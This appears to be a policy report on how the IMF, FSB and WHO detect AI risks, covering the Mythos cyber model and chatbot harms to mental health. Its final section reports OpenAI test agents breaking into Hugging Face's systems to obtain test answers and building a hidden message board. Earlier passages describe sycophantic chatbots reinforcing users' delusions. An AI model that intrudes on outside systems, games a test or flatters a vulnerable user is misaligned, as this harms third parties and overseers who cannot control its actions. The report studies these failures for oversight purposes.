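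For its *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024, the IMF also drew on sources other than governments. Its staff counted patent applications for AI in algorithmic trading and held confidential talks with market participants, academics and companies that sell AI, according to the Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). Although the IMF has no right to demand anything from a company, the talks show that an agency can obtain some information by asking in private. But the FSB observes that such outreach is expensive and hard to repeat, and a company can leave out whatever would embarrass it.

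### Financial regulators and their indicators

Of these documents, the FSB's report of October 2025, written at the request of South Africa's G20 presidency, gives the frankest account of what financial authorities do not know. Early that year the FSB surveyed its members on how they monitor AI and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and from one international organisation. A large majority collected data on the use of AI in finance, most often by sending questionnaires to firms. Firms usually took part voluntarily, which biases the results towards those willing to answer. Fewer than half the authorities collected such data every year, and none did so more often. If a risky practice begins at a random moment between two yearly surveys, the next survey is six months away on average, and the answers then have to be analysed.

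The FSB had identified four vulnerabilities in 2024:

- *Dependence on outside suppliers.* Many financial firms may rely on a few AI companies, so that one failure disrupts all of them.
- *Market correlations.* Firms whose models share a design or training data may buy and sell the same things at the same moment and turn a fall into a crash.
- *Cyber risks.* AI helps attackers, and the AI systems that firms install give them new ways in.
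- *Model risk, data quality and governance.* Firms may rely on systems whose workings and training data they cannot check.

It then looked for ways to measure each. A direct indicator measures the vulnerability itself, and a proxy indicator is a measurable stand-in. For example, the number of critical AI services that depend on a single supplier is a direct indicator of concentration. The number of firms using each widely used pre-trained model is a proxy for market correlation, because firms that use the same model might act alike but don't necessarily do so.

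Authorities track supplier dependence better than any other vulnerability because they already had rules on outsourcing. British surveys found that outside suppliers implemented 33% of AI uses in the country's financial sector in 2024, up from 17% in 2022. The top three model suppliers accounted for 44% of all the model suppliers that firms named, up from 18%. Even this reporting is inconsistent, because when banks buy a model and adapt it, some report it as the supplier's and others as their own. Three banks running lightly altered copies of the same model could therefore look more independent of one another than they are.

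The Financial Stability Board notes that surveys on supplier dependence generally leave out the AI suppliers, and many of those companies are outside financial regulators' authority. A bank can report that it uses a certain model for credit decisions, but it can rarely report faults that the developer has found in that model.

Few respondents collected any data on market correlations linked to AI. Some asked firms to rank the danger of herding against other risks, which yields only opinions about correlation. The FSB reported that no direct indicator was available, and that nobody had a working measure of how AI models interact in a market or stress tests that would reveal it. It pointed to promising research by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, who found robust associations between ChatGPT outages and trading volume, the variance of returns, and the gap between buying and selling prices. An outage removes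 a widely shared tool for a few hours, so if the market changes, investors were probably relying on it. The method needs only public data, and an authority could apply it to any popular model, though it measures dependence on a tool more directly than it measures herding.

Proxies can also disagree, as two of the FSB's own examples do. The share of AI patents among all patent applications by the largest American banks rose for much of a decade, then levelled off over the last three years. A fortnightly survey by the US Census Bureau shows lenders' use of AI rising sharply in 2025. Both measures could be accurate, because a bank that buys a language model instead of inventing one has nothing to patent. Patents therefore probably became a worse guide to banks' use of AI at about the time that general-purpose AI arrived. The Census Bureau's survey is much more timely than any regulator's, but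 its coverage of the largest institutions, whose failure would matter most, is uneven.

The Financial Stability Board encourages national authorities to use the indicators and share data domestically, and offers to help align definitions across borders, but it does not set up its own data collection. Most respondents planned to collect more data.

### Use is easier to count than behaviour

In the previous section's example, a faulty update damages a model's arithmetic, causing errors in doses, payrolls and loan calculations. We can compare the agencies' instruments by asking which of them would detect this failure.

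| Instrument | What it examines | How often | Would it register the faulty update? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILO exposure index | Tasks in occupations | 2023 and 2025 | No |
| UNESCO readiness assessments | A country's laws, skills and infrastructure | One moment per assessment | No |
| UNESCO bias tests | The answers of three models | Once, in 2024 | Only if rerun on the new version with questions involving arithmetic |
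| WHO guidance | Nothing, since it is advice | – | Only where a government had ordered audits |
| IMF estimates of jobs and preparedness | Occupations and national statistics | Occasional studies | No |
| FSB indicators | Use of AI by financial firms | Yearly at most among authorities surveyed | Perhaps, through incident reports or customer complaints |

Most of the instruments measure how far AI has spread within a sector, or how ready the sector is for it. The ILO index does address what AI can do, but it is based on people's opinions and an AI assistant's extrapolation from them. Only UNESCO's bias tests observed models at work. The FSB suggests using public leaderboards, which rank models by performance and price, but its purpose is to judge whether a bank could replace one supplier with another.

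There are good reasons for this. Sector agencies employ economists, doctors and lawyers, and have long experience collecting data in their own fields. If each of them tested models separately, they would duplicate one another's work and that of the government institutes that already test models. Data on use also becomes valuable once someone finds a fault in a model. If regulators had the register of critical AI services that the FSB proposes, they could learn within a day which banks ran the faulty model and warn them. Without the register, they would have no list for directing a developer's warning to the right people.

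But a register helps with the third and fourth steps of detection, sharing and warning. It does little for the first two, because a bad update doesn't immediately change the number of banks using a model. Usage figures also tend to look best when a risk is growing, since more firms adopt a model as it becomes more capable, and people take rising adoption as progress. To detect the risk itself, an agency would need measurements that change when the model does, such as answers to a fixed set of questions after every release, or complaints sorted by the model involved. The FSB lists customer complaints among its possible indicators for fraud and disinformation, and calls them a first signal. Sorting them by model would take little work if customers and firms knew which model was involved, but they often don't.

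The FSB proposes counting AI-related cyber attacks on financial firms, but that count can rise only after attackers have begun to use a model's new ability. Testing the model before its release could reveal the ability earlier. The FSB published its list some months before 2026, when it and the IMF warned about AI and cyber attacks.

The measurement gap is widest for misaligned systems, meaning those whose goals or decisions depart from what their makers or users intended. The Financial Stability Board treats misalignment as a separate vulnerability but admits that specific indicators are hard to identify because methods for finding such systems are poorly developed. For now, it suggests using firms' model inventories to estimate the share of critical systems that are not set up to stay within legal and ethical limits. However, a bank could count only the systems it already knew to be faulty.

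## How did financial bodies learn of the Mythos cyber risk?

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model so good at finding weaknesses in software that the company would not release it to the public. Within eight days, the heads of the IMF and the FSB had both spoken about it. They were reacting to news from Anthropic. The FSB's 2025 indicators could hardly have prompted them, because nobody had reported an attack that used Mythos.

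### A leak, then an announcement

The public first heard of Mythos by accident. On March 26, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files where anyone could find them. One was a draft blog post that described Mythos as far ahead of all other models in cyber capabilities. Anthropic blamed human error and confirmed that a few customers were already testing the model.

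Three days later Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic was privately warning top government officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. The officials were almost certainly American, since Anthropic's April announcement mentioned talks only with the US government. At least one government therefore had the warning nine days or more before Anthropic published it.

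The IMF and the FSB apparently had no early warning of the risk. The American Treasury and central bank both belong to the FSB, but its main message to G20 ministers, a letter from its chair, Andrew Bailey, did not include AI among the areas for closer monitoring. The letter, published on April 13, six days after the announcement, named government bond markets, asset valuations and private credit (FSB, 2026). The officials whom Anthropic had warned may not have included the ones who deal with the FSB, or Bailey may have settled the text weeks earlier.

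Outsiders could learn a good deal from Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), which reported that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Anthropic gave the model to eleven partner organisations, including JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. It attributed the model's hacking ability to its general skill at coding and reasoning, so an agency that monitored only specialised hacking tools would have had no reason to look at it.

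### Eight days in April

The US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called Wall Street's leaders to an urgent meeting that same week. Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, discussed the risk on April 12 because an interviewer asked her about that meeting. Until then the interview had dealt with AI only as a threat to jobs. In CBS News' *Full transcript* (2026), she answered that the world could not yet protect the monetary system against massive cyber risks, and that "time is not our friend on this one".

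Bailey, who is also governor of the Bank of England, followed with remarks at Columbia University on April 15. The Next Web's *Anthropic is briefing the Financial Stability Board* quotes him recalling that he woke up, he thought on the previous Friday, to find that Anthropic might have found a way "to crack the whole cyber risk world open". That Friday was April 10, so by his own account the chair of the FSB learned of the risk about three days after it became public.

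FSB representatives discussed Mythos the same Wednesday, on the sidelines of the IMF and World Bank spring meetings in Washington. Claims Journal reported that the board was collecting information from its members to share. Tiff Macklem, the governor of the Bank of Canada, who runs the FSB's risk-monitoring committee, said there was no immediate attack or crisis but that AI was changing the landscape. Some attendees worried that countries outside the United States were at a disadvantage because they had little access to the model.

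The spring meetings opened six days after Anthropic's announcement and brought most of the world's finance ministers and central bankers to one city. If the company had published in July, they would probably have taken longer to start discussing the risk.

| Step | Event | Date | Days from the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Press reports the leaked draft | March 26 | 12 before |
| Signal | Press reports private warnings to officials | March 29 | 9 before |
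| Recognition | Georgieva's interview | April 12 | 5 after |
| Recognition | Bailey's speech | April 15 | 8 after |
| Sharing | FSB members discuss Mythos | April 15 | 8 after |
| Sharing | Press reports a planned briefing by Anthropic | May 18 | 41 after |
| Warning | IMF article | May 7 | 30 after |
| Warning | FSB statement after its Plenary meeting | by June 2 | 56 after |
| Warning | Bailey's letter to the G20 | August 31 | 146 after |

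Georgieva's interview was also a warning of sorts, and if it counts as one, the last step took five days. But she gave no advice that a central bank could act on, and such advice took one to five months. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on June 2, predicted that many other developers would have models of this class within six to twelve months and might release them without safeguards. Bailey's letter came almost three months into that period.

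The delay mattered less in some countries, because American and British authorities had briefed their own banks in April and Japan's largest banks were receiving Mythos by May. An international warning is most useful to regulators without such contacts, and they waited longest for it. The IMF thought emerging and developing economies might be disproportionately exposed, since attackers look for weak defences.

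### The briefing that Bailey requested

On May 18 the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic would, at Bailey's request, brief the FSB's finance ministries and central banks on the flaws Mythos had found. Reuters could not confirm the story, and neither Anthropic nor the FSB immediately replied to its questions (*Anthropic to brief global financial watchdog on cyber flaws exposed by Mythos*). The date of the briefing was not public, and there seems to be no public confirmation that it took place.

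If the briefing took place, it may have influenced the FSB's decision-making body, the Plenary, which met in London on June 1. Afterwards the FSB said that frontier models might sharply increase cyber risk, and that software fixes, though important, could add to the problem if firms rushed them, according to MLex's *Global financial watchdog raises concerns over frontier AI models* (2026). The next day Anthropic wrote that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to checking, disclosing and repairing them. The two concerns are similar, but anyone who had followed the case since April could have arrived at them without a briefing.

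Bailey had to ask, and a company that preferred not to discuss its model with foreign officials could have declined.

### From a software flaw to a financial shock

The IMF's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026), published on May 7, gives the fullest account of why a hacking tool should concern economists. It argues that because banks share software, cloud services and payment networks, an AI system that finds flaws quickly and cheaply makes it more likely that attackers will discover a weakness in a widely used product and strike many institutions at once. Attackers also have an advantage because exploiting a flaw can take less time than repairing it.

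Shared software can make simultaneous bank outages much more likely without raising any one bank's risk. Suppose, for illustration, that ten banks each have a 2% chance of a serious outage in any month. If the outages are independent, three or more banks go down together in fewer than one month in a thousand. If instead all ten run the same payment software and an outage can come only through a flaw in it, all ten go down together in one month out of fifty. A supervisor who examined the banks one at a time would see no difference, because each bank's chance of an outage is still 2%.

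From there, the IMF's economists describe several ways the damage can spread, and these can reinforce one another. Banks that cannot send payments leave other firms short of cash (a liquidity strain). Those firms would normally borrow from other banks, but few may be working. They instead sell bonds or shares in a hurry, which lowers prices and reduces the value of the same assets at banks that were not attacked. Depositors who cannot tell which banks are safe may withdraw their money from all of them. The resulting losses can make a bank insolvent, even if the software that failed can be repaired.

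The IMF's economists also saw reasons for calm. Few people had access to such models in May, and the closed, specialised programs that banks use are harder to attack than open-source software, whose code anyone can read. They expected both protections to weaken quickly. A longer paper at the end of June, *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026), argued that the danger came less from new kinds of attack than from AI increasing the scale of existing ones. It advised banks to limit the "blast radius" of a breach, the damage it can do before someone contains it.

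This analysis is useful and suits its readers. Its argument about banks also applies almost word for word to hospitals, which buy their record systems from a handful of suppliers too.

### Hospitals, power stations and telephone networks

IMF staff explained in their article that cyberattacks can spread between sectors because finance shares its digital foundations with energy, telecommunications and public services. The June paper recommended a "whole-of-nation" approach for the same reason. But the detailed advice concerned bank supervision, stress tests and the continuity of payments. The analysis covered harms such as postponed hospital operations and towns without water only so far as they might affect the financial system.

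Several other bodies, mostly national, were watching the wider problem. In the United States, the one with the broadest remit is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect everything from banks to power plants and shares information about threats between sectors. Anthropic had briefed CISA. Two weeks after the announcement, the agency still could not use the model, although the National Security Agency could, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). CISA had also lost more than a third of its staff. The Treasury, meanwhile, was negotiating its own access. California's emergency services office published an explanatory bulletin, Cal OES's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), on April 28, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned organisations that they would have to repair software faster.

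Anthropic's choice of partners favoured finance at first. JPMorganChase was a launch partner, whereas power, water, healthcare and communications "weren't well represented" in the initial group, as Anthropic acknowledged in June when it invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries. Those sectors got the chance to search their own systems eight weeks later than JPMorganChase. The lag probably reflects which firms Anthropic already dealt with and which had security teams able to use the model. An order based on need would have been the reverse, since water and gas suppliers were already struggling for resources.

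Other sectors could learn of the financial warning from the IMF's public article and from newspaper coverage of Bailey's letter, but the letter was addressed to finance ministers and central bank governors. A health minister would have learned of it from a cabinet colleague or the press, and neither the IMF nor the FSB had a duty to tell the WHO.

Bailey pushed hardest against these limits in his letter of August 31. He wrote that for the financial system "the most immediate concern" about frontier AI was its effect on cyber risk. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026) reported that he told firms to prepare for disruption at many companies at once. He also asked governments to support the safe release and deployment of AI models as a priority. Central banks do not control the release of AI models, so other parts of government would have to act on this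 request. The FSB (2026) added that it was considering what it could do "within its mandate and expertise".

The board's expertise may limit it as much as its mandate does. Martin notes that the letter followed security tests at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute in which advanced models took unauthorised action against other organisations' systems. Such behaviour is alarming whether or not a bank is the target. Yet the board's summary of the letter mentions the models' growing autonomy in only one clause, and the practical advice that follows is about recovery plans and suppliers. Bank supervisors can inspect a recovery plan, but they have no obvious way to inspect how a model behaves in a laboratory.

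The FSB's main AI guidance in 2026 had a similar gap. In June it proposed twelve sound practices for financial firms that adopt AI, and it had finalised them by October 12 (Basar, 2026, *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins*). *FSB sets AI guidelines for global financial institutions* (RegTech Analyst) reported that the board acknowledged it had not designed the practices for the risks of frontier models, though some would help. The IMF's October stability report counted cyber threats among its three main risks. By then, six months after the announcement, the financial sector had thoroughly recognised the danger.

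### Fast recognition or a talkative developer?

One can read the case as a success. Two international bodies understood the significance of a technical announcement within about a week, and one of them was exchanging information with its members on the eighth day. The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report, October 2024* (2024) had already listed increased cyber risk among the possible effects of AI. In October 2025 the FSB chair had named it too, and had promised surveillance that would recognise new vulnerabilities more quickly. Because officials already knew of this kind of risk, they needed little persuading when an example arrived.

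The speed looks less impressive when measured from late 2025, when Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model against roughly 30 targets, including financial institutions, with the AI doing 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In February 2026 OpenAI classed one of its own models as highly capable in cybersecurity for the first time. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* traces the trend through the models of 2025. All this was public, and it included real attacks on the sector that the IMF and the FSB monitor. Some of their staff surely noticed, but neither body raised an alarm comparable to April's. The difference in April was that Anthropic publicized the risk more forcefully and an American cabinet member had called in the banks.

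The second reading, dependence on the developer, therefore seems to me the stronger one. Anthropic discovered the ability, judged how serious it was, chose the day of publication and decided who could check. Fortune (2026) noted at the time that a single company was in effect choosing who could use one of the most advanced cyber capabilities ever developed. Anthropic had good reasons to speak, and one was commercial, since a warning that a model is dangerously capable also advertises it. Regulators without access could not easily separate the warning from the advertising. Anthropic's goodwill was also not enough to guarantee access. Axios' *"They screwed us": Personality clashes sent Anthropic's models offline* (2026) reports that in June a US government directive suspended access to the company's newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after officials claimed that it had failed to honour an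 executive order on cybersecurity.

If Anthropic had stayed silent, news of the danger would probably have come out within weeks anyway. The draft leaked before Anthropic was ready, and by early May the IMF's economists were already discussing a restricted cyber version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 alongside Mythos. But the information still came from AI developers, since the draft leaked from Anthropic's files and OpenAI made the next announcement.

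## When did the WHO notice the effects of chatbots on mental health?

The WHO appears to have published its first statement devoted to the effects of chatbots on mental health on March 20, 2026, about 31 months after a psychiatrist had warned of them in print. The WHO's constitution names mental health, so there is little doubt that the agency should care when a chatbot user becomes suicidal or delusional. But the chatbots people confide in, such as ChatGPT, are sold as general assistants and need no approval from a health authority. The IMF published its article on Mythos 30 days after the announcement, but in that case a company had publicly described the danger, whereas any harm from chatbots happened to individual users in private.

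### From a hunch to a workshop

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist in Denmark, experimented with ChatGPT after its release and had a "gut feeling" that it could be risky for people prone to delusions. He described the concern in a journal editorial in August 2023, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. He argued then, as *The Parallel Consultation* summarises it, that the conversations feel real while the technology behind them is obscure, which leaves room for paranoia. He and others have since put more weight on sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users and praise them. Developers train chatbots partly on feedback from users, who like to hear that they are right. Sycophancy is a problem for someone who has begun to believe that strangers are plotting against him, because he needs a listener who doubts it.

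After the editorial, chatbot users and especially their relatives wrote to Østergaard about their experiences. For a while, these messages may have given him as much information about the hazard as any health agency had.

Another signal came in August 2024, when *Do AI Chatbots Incite Harmful Behaviours in Mental Health Patients?* (Patel and Hussain, 2024) cited evidence that some popular chatbots accentuate their users' negative feelings. That year Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old American, died by suicide after an intense relationship with chatbots on Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters (SmarterArticles, *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly*, 2026). His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company in October. In August 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* described a 56-year-old man with a history of mental illness whose paranoid beliefs ChatGPT had apparently confirmed, with fatal results.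 By then a journal had accepted a second editorial by Østergaard, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions* (2025), which moved "from guesswork to emerging cases". He wanted clinicians to write up their patients' cases, and researchers to interview people who had been deluded and to run experiments on volunteers.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users, more than a million people, showed signs of severe distress such as suicidal thoughts. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous et al., 2026) points out that the estimate relies on OpenAI's own classifiers and that nobody outside the company has verified it. The estimate also includes many people who would have been in distress without a chatbot.

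| Date | Event | Time until the WHO's update |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Østergaard's first editorial | About 31 months |
| October 2024 | Lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death | About 17 months |
| August 2025 | Press report of a death after ChatGPT apparently fed a man's paranoia | About 7 months |
| October 2025 | OpenAI's estimate of users in distress | About 5 months |
| January 29, 2026 | Expert workshop with WHO support | 50 days |
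| March 20, 2026 | WHO's update | – |

The 31-month figure is a little unfair to the WHO, since an agency that pursued every psychiatrist's hunch would have no time for other work. By August 2025, however, there had been a lawsuit over a child's death and several press reports of severe delusions, and a specialist had received many letters. The delay is probably most fairly measured from then, which makes it seven months. Some WHO staff had recognised the risk before the update appeared, since they spoke about it at the workshop.

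### What the WHO published in March

WHO's *Towards responsible AI for mental health and well-being* (2026) carries the label "Departmental update". It is an account of an online meeting of just over 30 experts. The organiser was the Delft Digital Ethics Centre, a Dutch university institute that is also a WHO collaborating centre, meaning an outside body that supports the agency's work. The central worry was that people, particularly the young, were seeking emotional support from generative AI tools "neither designed nor tested for mental health". The experts made three recommendations:

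1. Governments, health systems and industry should treat the use of generative AI as a public mental health concern, and their response should cover all generative AI, including tools that nobody intended for mental health.
2. Impact assessments and monitoring of AI should include its effects on mental health, from clinical symptoms to long-term outcomes such as emotional dependence.
3. Developers of mental health tools should design them with specialists and with people who have lived with mental illness, including young people.

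The first recommendation matters most for detection, because a health agency that monitored only products sold as therapy would miss ChatGPT. Under this recommendation, the agency would monitor products for harm regardless of how they are marketed.

The recommendations are the experts' own, not the WHO's. The organisers' account, Mondai's *Towards Responsible AI for Mental Health & Well-being*, says the results will feed into a roadmap for "key actors such as the WHO", so the agency is one of the audiences for the advice. The organisers also wrote of a public mental health "risk" where the WHO wrote "concern". Trade publications attributed the recommendations to the WHO itself. HTN's *WHO issues three recommendations for responsible AI use in mental health* (2026) did so in its headline, and EMJ's *Experts Urge Global Recognition of AI as Public Mental Health Concern* told doctors what "WHO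 recommended this month".

The misreading may have done some good, since doctors pay more attention to the WHO than to a workshop. But the update gave health ministries little to act on. It included no request for governments to report cases, no definition of a case and no timetable.

The WHO has kept working on the subject since then. It is setting up a consortium of collaborating centres on AI for health, whose candidate members met in Delft that same week in March. In July the WHO's European office warned that countries were adopting AI faster than they were learning to govern it, but the warning concerned hospitals' diagnostic tools (Stanciuc, 2026, *WHO warns Europe’s AI health governance gap is becoming irreversible*). The office has also published a digital mental health roadmap for 2027 to 2035 and a report on regulating digital mental health technology, which grew out of discussions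 among regulators, developers, patients and academics. In October WHO experts attended an American research conference on the psychological effects of chatbots. On November 23 El Plural's *La inteligencia artificial puede escucharte, pero no es tu psicóloga* (2026) reported the agency's latest warning, that apps and AI can widen access to psychological care while leaving out the people who need it most.

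This work has been steady and mostly concerns how health systems should use and regulate digital tools. There is still no agreement on whether a general chatbot counts as a mental health technology. At the January workshop, Holly Coole, of Britain's medicines and medical devices regulator, asked for a global consensus on when a digital tool qualifies as a medical device.

### Why nobody was counting

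Coole's question explains much of the delay. British regulators consider a product's intended purpose, the manufacturer's claims and how people use it. A product sold as a treatment for depression is therefore likely to count as a medical device, while one sold as help with anything probably isn't. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration had not authorised any AI chatbot for mental health by November 2026, according to *Science & Tech Spotlight* from GAO, Congress's auditors. Yet nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025.

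The classification matters for detection because makers of medical devices generally have to report serious injuries to regulators. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models*, propose a similar duty for chatbots, with oversight based on what a system enables people to do rather than how it is marketed. Their proposal concerns products built for conversations about health, and general assistants are further removed from medical-device regulation.

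Health ministries had no routine way to collect such cases. In February 2026 Danish researchers published a study of the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients, described in Aarhus University's *New research*. They had to search doctors' notes for the words "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", so they could find a case only if the patient had mentioned a chatbot and the doctor had written it down. Often nobody asks patients about chatbots. One Danish patient, a student in his twenties, told emergency staff during a manic episode that some of his ideas had developed in conversations with ChatGPT, but they did not pursue it. About six months after his discharge he read a newspaper article by a journalist who had looked for Danish cases and found none. His psychiatrist read the conversations only after he contacted the journalist. In them, the chatbot had encouraged him to believe that he belonged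 to a secret resistance movement.

Ordinary statistics would not have revealed the problem either. The Danish researchers found 38 patients whose chatbot use might have harmed them. If, for illustration, one in twenty of the 54,000 patients had become seriously worse in the same period anyway, that would be 2,700 people. Chance alone would typically move that total by about 50 in either direction, so nobody would notice 38 more. Governments report unusual disease events to the WHO under rules they use mainly for outbreaks, and scattered cases of delusion would be unlikely to trigger a report.

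OpenAI could search far more conversations than any psychiatrist could, and its estimate was the only large-scale one available. The company chose what to measure and when to publish it. The WHO has no right to ask for an updated estimate a year later, or for the same figure from Character.AI. Monthly counts would be enough for surveillance and would reveal nothing about any individual, so the agency would not need to read intimate conversations that few users would want it to see.

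### How strong is the evidence of harm?

Diel and colleagues searched five databases and found 119 relevant papers by August 2026. Thirty-two of these discuss possible harms without new data, and only seven deal with delusions or psychosis. The evidence varies greatly by type of harm.

*Delusions.* The evidence consists mainly of case reports, press accounts and the Danish records. The student's case is among the more persuasive, because neither he nor his family had a history of mental illness and he had taken no drugs. But he was finishing a thesis while several relatives were seriously ill, and nobody can know what would have happened without ChatGPT. The 38 patients in the Danish study already had psychiatric conditions, and the researchers had no comparison group. *The Parallel Consultation* concludes that such evidence can suggest mechanisms but cannot establish that chatbots cause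 or worsen psychosis. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, was less careful. Its AI incident monitor logged the Danish study on February 23, almost a month before the WHO's update. The entry, OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), includes an AI-generated explanation that chatbot use had "directly led to" worse illness and even suicides, which the study could not show.

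Of the 36 papers on dependence, 19 compare people at a single moment and therefore cannot separate cause from effect. In a randomised trial with 981 participants, people who used a chatbot more had worse psychological and social outcomes and were more dependent on it. But participants chose how much to use the chatbot rather than being randomly assigned an amount, so lonelier people may have talked to it more. A study that followed 3,843 adolescents found evidence for that direction. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression.

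Researchers commonly test chatbots for bad answers by writing messages as a troubled user might and grading the replies, as eighteen papers did. Chatbots usually gave adequate safety information when a message mentioned suicide, but they misjudged the severity of some cases, and quality varied widely across 14 popular products. These tests show that dangerous replies occur, but not how often real users receive one or what happens to them afterwards. A survey of people who use companion chatbots found that harmful content was uncommon.

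The best evidence that chatbots cause harm comes from three experiments in which people who had handed mental work to a chatbot did worse on later tasks. This harm is milder than psychosis or suicide and is a matter for UNESCO, if for any agency. The experiments are not evidence that chatbots cause psychosis or suicide.

### Was the WHO right to wait?

Given this evidence, the WHO arguably spoke too early, not too late. Østergaard himself is sure that chatbots can cause delusions, but says his personal opinion is "quite uninteresting" until someone tests it. A stern WHO warning in 2023, based on one editorial, might have frightened people away from help and, if it proved false, made the agency look foolish. Many people with depression have no therapist, and at the workshop the WHO's Kenneth Carswell noted that digital tools could help to close that gap. Studies of purpose-built programs such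 as Woebot and Wysa suggest benefits for depression and anxiety, according to *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI*.

That is a good defence of the WHO's silence in 2023, but a weaker one for 2025. The WHO published in March 2026 without the evidence it would have been waiting for, since nobody had yet shown that chatbots cause psychosis. Whatever standard the experts applied when they agreed on the word "concern", the evidence had arguably met it by autumn 2025.

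The gravest harms may never be proven, because no ethics committee would let researchers assign people at risk of psychosis to months of conversation with a flattering chatbot. Doctors will have to judge by comparing patients, as they do for many rare side effects of medicines, and they need records to do that. According to JMIR Publications, which publishes research on digital health, 6.7% of participants in trials of mental health apps got worse, but most studies did not report any adverse events, so regulators had to make decisions without that information.

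The argument for waiting also depends on a public warning being the WHO's only option. The WHO could have asked governments to have psychiatric services record whether new patients used chatbots heavily, without alarming the public. In the earlier illustration, in which missing a real risk does four times as much damage as a false warning, a warning is worthwhile once the probability of the risk exceeds 20%. If a request for data does a twentieth as much damage as a false warning and prevents half the damage from a real risk, it is worthwhile at any probability above about 2.5%. The 2024 lawsuit and Østergaard's letters surely made the risk at least that probable.

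The workshop's second recommendation comes close to such a request, but it concerns monitoring AI products. The patients turn up at clinics, and a Danish team found 38 of them with only a word search.

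## Which AI risks belong to no agency?

The WHO was slow to speak about chatbots, and the financial bodies depended on Anthropic's announcement, but mental health was clearly the WHO's responsibility and bank stability was the IMF's. No agency is clearly responsible for some other AI risks. One is loss of control over AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own instead of only answering questions. Another is that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a risk that several bodies cover in part.

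In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose online library of AI models and datasets serves more than 18 million developers. OpenAI was measuring the agents' hacking ability, with some safeguards deliberately reduced. The agents broke in to get the answers to the test, and no person directed the individual steps.

### The victim noticed first

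| Date (2026) | Event | Days since OpenAI's first sighting |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | An OpenAI team sees an agent posting messages and using the internet without permission | 0 |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and OpenAI staff advise that the test need not stop | 32 |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident, and resumes testing within days | 40 |
| About July 13 | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and stops it | 48 |
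| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | 51 |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face | 55 |
| July 21 | OpenAI makes the cause public | 56 |
| August 26 | OpenAI and outside investigators publish reports | 92 |
| September 21 | The UN's scientific panel on AI publishes its assessment | 118 |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company had reported the attack to law enforcement and still did not know which model was behind it. To sort through more than 17,000 recorded actions, its staff first tried leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the work. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, which anyone can download and run. Few victims could have done this. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the American security think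 tank IST, points out that Hugging Face was an unusual target because it is an AI company that defends itself with AI, and that intruders might have done far more damage elsewhere before anyone noticed them.

OpenAI had a warning sign seven weeks before Hugging Face did. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know that the agents had built themselves a message board, or why it mattered, although another team had seen signs of it in May. Agencies with separate remits might also fail to share evidence because of confidentiality rules or rivalry. Here the evidence did not reach the right people within a single company, even though no treaty restricted sharing it.

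Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, counted 64 days between the May sighting and July 29, when OpenAI found the last running copy of the model. They also report that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. Staff like these are often the first people to give warning, and no sector agency has a channel for their warnings.

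OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company at first treated the breach mainly as a security problem and later concluded that misaligned behaviour had driven it. How a developer classifies an incident affects who gets told. There are obvious people to tell about a security breach, such as the police, the victim and the makers of the faulty software, but nobody has the job of receiving reports that a model pursued its task in ways its developer never intended.

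### Whom OpenAI had to tell

OpenAI had no clear legal duty to report the breach to any government. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien note in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* that US federal law does not require reports on internal models or incidents involving them. They think the incident probably falls below the thresholds in the state laws of California, Illinois and New York, and those laws require little more than a summary anyway.

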